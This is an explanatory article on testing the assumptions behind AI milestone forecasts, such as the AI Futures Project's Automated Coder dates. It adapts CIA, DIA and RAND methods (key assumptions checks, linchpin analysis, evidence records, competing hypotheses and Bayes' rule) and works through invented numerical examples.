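# Checking the assumptions behind AI milestone forecasts against contrary evidence

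## What is an assumption in a forecast of an AI milestone?

In AI forecasting, a milestone is a defined level of AI capability, such as the ability to do all the programming at a large AI company. A milestone forecast estimates when an AI system will first reach that level. Data alone don't determine that date, so a forecaster also has to decide what will count as success, how capable present systems are, how progress will continue and what the world will be like in the meantime. Each of these decisions is an assumption, which is a claim that the forecaster takes as true and that would change the forecast if it were false. An assumption is load-bearing if the forecast would change by a large amount if it were false.

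### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability of an event, or the date by which the event reaches a given probability. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, each gave dates for when AI would take over programming at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo's forecast, as of August 2026, was a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Halstead's dates for the same probabilities were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. People usually quote the median, which is the 50% date, but the later dates are also part of the forecast. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. The group has since moved towards earlier dates. In November,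 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an even more advanced milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

A scenario describes a course of events and need not carry a probability. The best-known example in this field, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, and describes it as "one of many possible futures". Many readers took the title for a prediction of the date. Its authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Their medians were later because the probability has a long tail of late dates, so one early year can be more likely than any other even though most of the probability lies after it.

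Scenarios can be useful without a probability attached. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare them with military contingency plans, which planners draw up without first agreeing how likely the contingency is. A forecast can be tested more strictly, because its author can turn out to have assigned probability to the wrong outcomes.

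### The Automated Coder and three measures of progress

The milestone in the August forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The choice is hypothetical, so the milestone can arrive without any company dismissing anyone.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. At an uplift of 2x, engineers finish in one day what would have taken them two. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so forecasters usually track uplift minus 1 and ask how long it takes to double.

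A second measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long skilled people take on a large set of software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is not how long an AI can work unattended, a common misreading that METR (2026) corrected. When an AI can do a task, it usually finishes much faster than a person.

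Time horizons have grown past the range of the original tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

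The third measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the research group Epoch AI, benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, tend to become too easy within one to three years, so no single test can track progress for long. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. It works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI calls an index value by itself "an abstract number", and it becomes meaningful only in relation to something else. For instance, the AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index.

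### Four kinds of assumption

The simplest model in the August update shows where assumptions enter. It supposes that the excess of coding uplift over one grows exponentially, which means that it doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, an uplift of 20x at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

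In this formula, the uplift at the milestone serves as the milestone's definition. Kokotajlo chose 20x, although the group's full model implied 32x. The choice hardly matters here, since 32x would add less than four months. Definitions matter much more in other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to use the machines. Definitions also affect forecasts of a milestone within a few years. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, a different definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median wait in such forecasts. The blog's own milestone is a company that could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress.

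Today's uplift is a measured input, but the measurements differ. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave 4x, which Lifland and colleagues thought was probably an overestimate. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4x would bring the milestone forward to September 2027, and an uplift of 1.2x would delay it to May 2029.

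A measurement can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. METR's original tasks are tidy, self-contained and automatically scorable, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that ordinary work rarely is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is widening. METR's November results partly support this. Models kept improving quickly where a computer could check the answer, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. However, METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields of work, starting from different levels.

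Trend assumptions are about how fast a quantity is growing now and whether that pace will hold. The current pace is easier to check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead were using a doubling time of four to four and a half months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month pace.

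It is much harder to say whether the pace will hold. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that shortages of chips, energy or investment could slow growth, while AI that speeds up AI research could quicken it. The group also argues that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must at some point grow towards infinity, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A steady pace in the past is not enough to predict the future pace, because equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

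Background conditions are easy to forget because they don't appear in the formula, which would give the same date even if a government ordered a pause. AI 2027's supplementary *Timelines Forecast* lists several: no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The group's forecasts of November 2026 also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

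### Two forecasters with the same data

Forecasters can agree on every measurement and still disagree because they assume different trends. Suppose that in January 2027 two forecasters both accept that coding uplift is 2x, that its excess over 1x took six months to double last time, and that the milestone will arrive at 17x. The excess must grow from 1 to 16, which is four doublings. Forecaster A assumes that each doubling will take six months. Forecaster B expects progress to get harder, so that each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before.

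| Coding uplift | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | July 2027 | October 2027 |
| 5x | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| 9x | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| 17x (milestone) | January 2029 | February 2033 |

They end up four years apart, but their first testable disagreement is a three-month gap over when uplift will reach 3x. They could easily fail to detect that gap, because real measurements of uplift range from 1.04x to 4x. The example is invented, but the situation is common. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

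Real models can be at least as sensitive to a single assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines the early-2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model, which had 33 parameters. One of them determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

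### Why a date can look better supported than it is

In many fields, a forecaster can check a suspicious date against a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable cases. For example, an insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down by counting fires among similar houses. No company has a record of earlier Automated Coders, so an unusual trend assumption is harder to challenge than it would be in insurance.

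Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to judge it less strictly, makes this worse. Uplift estimates vary so widely that a forecaster who expects fast progress can cite the Anthropic survey and a sceptic can cite the METR study. In a footnote to its August update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its team might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing parameters. They had tried to choose the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

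Agreement between methods can also mislead. The August update estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder in three ways, from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. The three dates were close together, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. That reason is limited because the methods estimate the capability an Automated Coder needs differently, but all use the same model of how quickly AI companies will reach it. An error in that model would shift all three dates together, so they would still agree.

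The forecasts also shared a background condition that the group had not settled. The supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In August the authors admitted that they "hadn't thought much about this" and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. They then decided that all their forecasts would describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. Before that decision, a government-ordered pause would have counted against the forecasts as the group had described them, but not as some of the authors understood them.

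## How is the evidence for and against each assumption recorded?

An evidence record is a dated table that lists, for each assumption, the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the evidence for its rivals. It is meant to prevent mistakes like the one the AI Futures Project found in August 2026, when it realised that some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite of what its documents implied about government slowdowns. Intelligence agencies and military planners have often had similar trouble, and they try to prevent it by writing down their assumptions and questioning each one. A usable record combines methods from the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency and the research institute RAND, because each covers only part of the job.

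### The Key Assumptions Check

The Key Assumptions Check is a procedure for listing and questioning the assumptions behind a judgement. It belongs to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of methods that help analysts cope with incomplete information and the limits of their own minds. The US Army teaches the same check to officers whose job is to challenge their own side's plans. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Teaming Handbook* gives it in four steps:

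1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that the conclusion needs.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it has to be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
4. Cut the list to the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and note what conditions or information might make each of them fail.

An analyst or a team can do this in an hour or two. The best time is the start of a project, though a second check just before the conclusion is final can also catch a flawed premise. Step 2 is usually the hardest, because people hold many assumptions without knowing it.

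Kokotajlo's simple calculation, which gave May 2028 for the Automated Coder, illustrates these steps. The date is the conclusion. The premises include the three numbers in the formula and the assumptions that every doubling takes the same time and that no government orders a pause. Those two assumptions stay on the list because either could be false and the date depends heavily on both. The exact uplift at the milestone can come off the list because it hardly affects the date.

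The university adds seven questions. Two are about how confident the analyst is in the assumption and what explains that confidence. It helps to answer them separately, since an analyst can be very sure of something mainly because colleagues keep repeating it. Another is about what circumstances or information would undermine the assumption, and the answer gives the analyst something specific to look for.

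The analyst also asks whether the assumption was true in the past but is less true now. For example, METR's data supported a seven-month doubling time for time horizons in 2025, but a year later seven months looked too long.

Another question is whether the supposed assumption is really a key uncertainty. If it is, a forecaster should probably give it a range of values instead of a single one. The remaining questions are whether and how the conclusion would change significantly if the assumption were wrong, and whether the exercise has revealed new factors that need analysis.

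The check ends with a list of assumptions and their weak points. It has no place to record findings from the following months, so it can start an evidence record but can't replace one.

### Linchpin analysis

The CIA began to insist on explicit assumptions after a failure in 1990. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait, its analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) says they based this judgement on one assumption, that Iraq would need several years to recover from its long war with Iran. The assumption was so common that analysts rarely examined it, and they didn't recognise how heavily their conclusion depended on it.

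Douglas MacEachin, who took charge of the CIA's analysis in 1993, spent his weekends reading papers his analysts had published. He found that about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgements, and that another third were badly argued, as Davis recounts in the introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). One of MacEachin's predecessors, Robert Gates, had raised standards quickly in the 1980s by sending back weak drafts. But analysts had no guidelines for meeting those standards and wasted a lot of effort.

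MacEachin therefore gave them a method, linchpin analysis. The analyst first picks the factors most likely to decide the outcome, which MacEachin called drivers, and then states the assumptions about them that the argument depends on, called linchpins. In the Iraqi case, the condition of Iraq's army and economy was a driver, and the claim that recovery would take years was a linchpin. The analyst also names triggers, plausible developments that could invalidate a linchpin, and signposts, early signs that the conclusion needs revision.

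MacEachin thought analysts had been competing to control the final prediction when they should have been examining the case for it. He wanted readers to know which linchpin assumptions had thin evidence, which were highly uncertain, and which had no evidence beyond past practice or a logical extension of what was known. Many assumptions about AI are extensions of this kind. For example, researchers have found that time horizons have doubled every few months, but the assumption that they will keep doing so is an extrapolation, and a record should mark it as one.

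Nearly all the CIA's analysts and their managers took a course in these standards in 1996 and 1997. In May 1998, India's new government kept a campaign promise to resume nuclear testing, and critics faulted the CIA for not expecting it. According to Davis, two official reviews found once again that analysts and managers gave too little attention to testing assumptions. One review, by the CIA's inspector general, cited pressure on analysts for speed, brevity and decisive judgements.

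MacEachin suggests another cause in his foreword to Heuer's book. Analysts tend to interpret new information through their existing premises instead of using it to test them. In some past failures, they already had information that should have made them doubt a premise. Recording contrary evidence separately is one way to keep it from getting lost in the main argument.

### Assumption-Based Planning

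RAND developed a related method for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating from current trends to a most likely future, which works poorly when no single future is very likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan instead. Planners identify the plan's important assumptions, find the ones that events could overturn, and then choose signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

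They count any assertion about the future that underlies a plan as an assumption, however certain it seems. They left certainty out of the definition because people often mistake judgements for facts. In their example, the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks sounds like a fact but rests on indirect measurement. Much the same is true of the statement that coding uplift is 2x today.

A planner tests whether an assumption is important by supposing that it is false and asking whether the plan would have to change significantly. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but fighting alone would not have changed its plans, so this assumption was unimportant. If its long-range weapons were ineffective, however, the plan would be in serious trouble. Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such important assumptions load-bearing.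 The same test works on forecasting models. In the AI Futures Project's model, the parameter for whether successive doublings get easier or harder is clearly load-bearing.

An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. The planner asks what could happen, without trying to predict what will. During the Cold War, the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if, for example, the Europeans had asked the troops to leave or the Soviet threat had disappeared. The Soviet threat did disappear, though Dewar and colleagues doubt that planners would have picked that as the most plausible event.

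RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's missions, so that they would rely less on current trends. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Some asked whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman, or whether another country had become a military superpower. The researchers used the questions to identify changes the experts considered possible, then matched those changes with the assumptions they would break. AI forecasters could easily use the same exercise. Someone who imagined waking in 2035 and having to guess whether an Automated Coder existed might first ask whether governments had restricted the training of large models.

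Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable need signposts. Dewar and colleagues define a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in an assumption's vulnerability, and they found "clearly" the hardest requirement to satisfy. In one of their imagined futures, the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not establish this, and they thought even seven in a row might not. They advise planners to count such events for and against the assumption and judge what combination would be enough. Technical changes are easier to track, because a new weapon is usually demonstrated a fairly predictable time before it is used in the field.

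By this standard, a coding uplift of 3x is a poor signpost because measurements of uplift differ widely. METR's time horizon is a better one, as long as it stays within the range that METR's tasks can measure.

A signpost can also be as specific as a person's name. In the 1980s the oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union, but if relations improved they might drop the limit and let in cheaper gas. Shell's planners listed people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Dewar and colleagues take the story from a book by Peter Schwartz, which gives no details of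 how Shell responded. One success is also not enough to show how often signposts work.

Shaping actions are meant to influence whether an assumption holds, while hedging actions prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of planning a dinner date, repairing an unreliable car beforehand is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging. Most forecasters have little influence over when an AI milestone arrives, so an evidence record doesn't need shaping actions. The rough equivalent of hedging is to work out in advance what the forecast will be if the assumption fails.

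### Source, quality and relevance

A list of evidence is of little use unless it indicates how far to trust each item. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's manual, sets out three separate checks for analysts to make.

In the source check, the analyst considers who produced the information. For published material, this means the author's background, purpose, past work and likely biases. The agency recommends doing this at the first full review of the information, before the analyst forms a bias for or against it.

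The quality check covers whether the information is complete and valid. Because an excellent source can pass on a third-hand rumour and one with a poor record can have critical information, the agency tells analysts to judge the information before considering its source. If considering the source then changes their view, they should be able to explain why.

In the relevance check, analysts decide whether an item bears on the question or on one of its possible answers. They often skip this check because the information seems important in its own right. If the question later changes, they may have to return to items they set aside.

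The two main measurements of coding uplift show why one overall grade would not be enough. METR's study does well on source, because METR specialises in evaluating AI, but less well on quality, because METR itself thought the result was too low. Anthropic's staff survey raises a question about motive, whatever its method, because Anthropic sells coding AI. Both are relevant to an assumption about today's uplift but are of little use for forecasting how fast uplift will grow.

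The Defense Intelligence Agency asks analysts to record the results of the checks in a spreadsheet alongside the evidence, because people give too much weight to the latest reports and forget their doubts about earlier ones. It also advises them to repeat the quality check from time to time, so that weak judgements don't gradually come to be treated as facts. The caveat about METR's uplift study could easily be lost in this way after others had quoted the number a few times.

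Another danger is circular reporting, in which several reports appear to confirm each other but all rely on the same original source. A milder version of this problem affects the AI Futures Project's three August estimates. They share a model of progress, so their agreement should not be recorded as three independent pieces of support.

### The fields of an evidence record

These methods cover most of what a record needs, but not how to word an assumption. An assumption such as "AI progress will continue" is hard to disprove because almost any result would fit it. The Uncertainty Project's *Assumptions*, a template for business strategy, asks people to state what is uncertain, what they will assume about it, and what event by what date would make them reconsider. A forecaster writing in December 2026 could assume that time horizons will double at least every five months, and promise to reconsider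 if the longest horizon has not quadrupled by October 2027.

Review dates come from ordinary record-keeping. The template *assumptions and issues log* has a space for each decision's next review date, and gives each issue a unique number so people can trace its history. The *Assumptions and decision log guide* recommends keeping assumptions, decisions and limitations in one place, because they go out of date and everyone involved needs to find them quickly.

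Together these sources give nine fields:

| Field | What to enter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One claim that an observation could contradict | Key Assumptions Check, with wording from The Uncertainty Project |
| Supporting evidence | Findings that explain why the forecaster believes it | Key Assumptions Check and linchpin analysis |
| Contrary evidence | Findings that are less likely if the assumption is true than if it is false | Key Assumptions Check, which asks what would undermine the assumption |
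| Alternative evidence | Findings that favour a rival, and rival readings of findings already in the record | Defense Intelligence Agency, which tells analysts to look for alternatives |
| Quality | Separate notes on the source, quality and relevance of each item | Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Signpost | Events that would show the assumption to be failing or holding | Linchpin analysis and Dewar and colleagues |
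| Date | When each entry was made, and when the next review is due | *assumptions and issues log* |
| Owner | The person who watches the signposts and updates the row | Adapted from Dewar and colleagues |
| Effect if false | The forecast that would replace the present one | Key Assumptions Check and Dewar and colleagues |

Contrary and alternative evidence are easy to confuse. Suppose the assumption is that rising benchmark scores reflect rising ability. Evidence that models with higher scores are no better at real work would be contrary. Evidence that some of the test questions had leaked into the models' training data would be alternative, because it offers another explanation for the same scores. A procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses extends this comparison by setting each finding against several explanations at once.

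Forecasters have to search deliberately for alternatives. In 1998 a US commission on missile threats, led by Donald Rumsfeld, criticised analysts for relying too much on how the Soviet Union had developed missiles. A country that bought or stole its technology might need far less testing, and so give much less warning. The commission's remedy, as Davis describes it, was to imagine other routes to a missile and work out what signs each would leave. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies similarly recommends a separate list of signposts for each hypothesis, and suggests listing signs that a development is not happening as well as signs that it is. People who disagree sharply can often agree on such a list, which gives them something more objective to argue about.

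The row's owner matters because outsiders often produce the relevant information. Dewar and colleagues note that the Army's planners depended on intelligence and technology specialists to watch foreign weapons. In AI, METR or Epoch AI may publish the measurement, but someone on the forecasting team has to notice it and update the row.

The "effect if false" entry should be a new forecast where possible, since "later" is too vague to act on. With a formula as simple as Kokotajlo's, working out the new date takes a minute. Forecasters can also use the entry to decide which rows deserve the most attention. Dewar and colleagues rank assumptions by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. An assumption with a 20% chance of failing and a five-year effect on the date would score 12 months, while one with a 50% chance of failing and a four-month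 effect would score two months.

### Objections from practice

Analysts most often complain that these methods take too long. Artner, Girven and Bruce heard this in almost all of their interviews for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, especially about work with short deadlines. Supporters reply that using the methods early saves time later, when analysts edit their work and get colleagues to agree to it. That is plausible, but the agencies did not routinely measure how the methods affected their work.

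An evidence record also takes longer than a Key Assumptions Check, which takes an hour or two. According to the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a list of signposts alone can take from a few hours to several days, and checking every piece of evidence takes longer still. Forecasters can save time by filling in complete rows only for the load-bearing assumptions, so a model with 33 parameters doesn't need 33 complete rows.

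A second complaint is that the record becomes a form to fill in after the real thinking is over. Artner and colleagues warn that the methods are unlikely to help if analysts apply them mechanically. Fishbein and Treverton (2004), in *Making Sense of Transnational Threats*, found that US agencies used such methods only sporadically, often as a "nice-to-have" supplement to ordinary analysis. Even good work can have no influence. In early 1941, senior US Navy officers wrote a secret report on a possible torpedo attack by carrier aircraft. Officials read it with interest and shelved it, and it seems to have had no effect on their thinking just before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

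Fishbein and Treverton would replace occasional exercises with continual review. Analysts would check their assumptions against all relevant incoming information and hold short, regular sessions on how they might be wrong. This also requires a workplace where people can admit mistakes safely, as they can on well-run aircraft carriers and in nuclear power plants. They concede that nobody can be confident that continual review would improve warning. An expert panel at the University of Melbourne concluded in Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis* that rigorous analysis doesn't require the same fixed method for every problem, although some outside structure helps. So for a forecaster, it is probably more important to keep looking for contrary evidence than to fill every cell.

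Fishbein and Treverton also doubt that structured analysis can help much with problems that have too many possible causes and too little reliable data to rule any out. Some assumptions in an AI forecast are like this. Whether a government will order a pause depends on elections, accidents and individual leaders, so the row for that assumption may contain little more than signposts. The growth of time horizons is measurable, however, so findings can count clearly for or against an assumption about it.

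The most serious objection is that people fill the list with trivial assumptions and miss the important ones. Dewar admits that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, including that the sun will rise tomorrow, and that a dangerous one can be overlooked among them. In the dinner example, it might be that the guest likes seafood. RAND's work for the Army suggests that this happens. The team and the people who wrote the Army's plan agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample of these that Dewar and colleagues published, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

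They advise looking for hidden assumptions in a plan's choices. A decision to stress attack over defence, for example, makes sense only if the world has certain features, whereas "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals very little, since no army would aim for the opposite. In a forecasting model, the equivalent choice is any point where the modeller chose one growth curve over another.

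Dewar also recommends showing the list to outsiders and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, which invites them to add a missing one that seems obvious. In late 2000, outsiders working with a manufacturing company noticed that its plans appeared to assume the economic boom would continue indefinitely. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished, so it was less surprised than it might have been but not fully prepared.

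Dewar and colleagues advise planners to keep doubtful assumptions on the list at least until they have checked which are vulnerable, although they consider 2,000 assumptions clearly too many. Each round of planning can add to the list, but planners can never know that they have found every important assumption.

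## How much should one finding count against an assumption?

A contrary finding should count against an assumption to the extent that the finding is less likely if the assumption is true than if it is false. An evidence record stores such findings, but forecasters need a separate method to weigh them. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, while Bayes' rule uses probabilities to compare explanations numerically.

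An invented case shows how the two methods work. A new AI model scores far higher than its predecessor on a coding benchmark, and a forecaster assumes the model has become more skilled in general. The score could also have risen because some test questions leaked into the model's training data, or because the model used more computation on each task. The forecaster then learns that scores also rose on newly written problems, that the model did no better on unrelated tasks, and that its computation per task tripled.

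### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer of the CIA developed ACH because analysts tended to pick the answer that seemed likeliest, check that the evidence fitted it, and stop there. As he explains in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, most of that evidence usually fits other answers too. His procedure makes analysts compare all the reasonable answers at once:

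1. Identify the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of people with different views.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
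4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and move evidence that doesn't help to separate them to another list.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is by trying to disprove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would show things taking a different course, which are signposts by another name.

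Heuer thought step 3 was perhaps the most important. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and works across the row to see how well it separates one hypothesis from another, which is its diagnosticity. A high temperature tells a doctor that a patient is ill, but it doesn't help much in deciding which illness. In Heuer's main illustration, the United States has bombed Iraq's intelligence headquarters, as it did in 1993, and analysts must judge whether Iraq will retaliate. Saddam Hussein's public statements have no diagnostic value, because he might promise one course and take the other, whichever he chooses. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

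In step 5 the analyst works down the columns and counts the minuses. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely. Pluses matter much less, because almost any reasonable hypothesis fits a long list of evidence. Heuer called this only a rough ranking, because evidence varies in importance and some inconsistencies are worse than others.

Later versions of ACH score evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but still add up only the negative scores. In an example from *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), hypothesis A has four scores of 2 and one of −2, while hypothesis B has three zeros, a 1 and a −1. B wins because its negative total is smaller, even though it has almost no support.

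For the benchmark case, an analyst might fill in the matrix like this:

| Finding | General skill | Leaked questions | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores also rise on newly written problems | + | − | + |
| No gain on unrelated tasks | − | + | 0 |
| Computation per task triples | 0 | 0 | + |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More computation comes first, and the other two explanations tie.

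### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule starts from odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a single claim, the rule is:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the assumption is true, divided by its probability if the assumption is false. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of an assumption, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a finding is only a third as likely if the assumption is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by one third gives 3 to 1, or 75%. The same finding would move a forecaster from 50% to 25%. A well-supported assumption can therefore remain probable after a clearly contrary finding. A finding with a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value and leaves the odds unchanged.

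It is often hard to say how probable a finding would be if the assumption were false, because an assumption can be false in many ways. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, give the example of a suspect's glove at a murder scene. An innocent suspect's glove could easily be there if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who might have planted it, but that is much less likely if the other suspect is a stranger. They therefore advise researchers to name the rival explanations and compare them directly. In the benchmark case, a gain on newly written problems is seven times as likely under general skill as under leaked questions, but no more likely than under more computation, so how strongly it supports general skill depends on the rival explanation.

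If the list of rival explanations is complete and only one can be true, the forecaster multiplies each explanation's starting probability, or prior, by the likelihood of each finding under that explanation. Dividing each result by their total gives the new probabilities, or posteriors. The likelihoods below are invented. For instance, the 0.7 in the first column means that if general skill explains the jump, there is a 70% chance of a gain on newly written problems.

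| | General skill | Leaked questions | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Scores also rise on newly written problems | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| No gain on unrelated tasks | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Computation per task triples | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Product of the column | 0.0280 | 0.0048 | 0.0945 |
| Posterior | 22% | 4% | 74% |

The probability of general skill rises from 50% to 60%, because the newly written problems nearly rule out a leak. It then falls to 37% when the model shows no gain on unrelated tasks, and to 22% when the forecaster learns about the computation.

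More computation ranks first under both methods. The runners-up, general skill and leaked questions, tie in the matrix, but under Bayes' rule general skill is 5.8 times as probable as leaked questions. The tie in the matrix would remain even if the analyst gave a minus to every likelihood below 0.5, because each runner-up would then have two minuses.

That 5.8 is the product of the priors, which favoured general skill by 2.5 to 1, and the evidence, which favours it by a further 2.3 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the priors contribute 52% of the total and the evidence 48%. Within the evidence, the newly written problems favour general skill by 7 to 1 and the tripled computation favours it by 4 to 3, but the unrelated tasks favour a leak by 4 to 1. Counting minuses ignores the priors and treats a likelihood of 0.1 the same as one of 0.2.

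People dispute the priors more often than any other part of the calculation. The philosopher Titelbaum (2024) points out that priors affect the answer however one rearranges the mathematics. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving every hypothesis the same prior, trying several sets of priors, or publishing only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own priors. With equal priors, the probabilities in the benchmark case are 14% for general skill, 6% for a leak and 80% for more computation. The choice of priors doesn't change which explanation is most probable here, only how far it leads the others.

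The likelihoods can be disputed too. To estimate one, Fairfield and Charman recommend imagining a world in which the hypothesis is true and asking how surprising the finding would be there. Someone might object that developers nearly always increase computation when they release a more skilled model, so the tripling would be expected under the general-skill hypothesis and its likelihood should be perhaps 0.8 instead of 0.4. The probability of general skill would then end at 36%, and that of the more-computation hypothesis at 61%. Heuer recommends this sort of check in his step 6.

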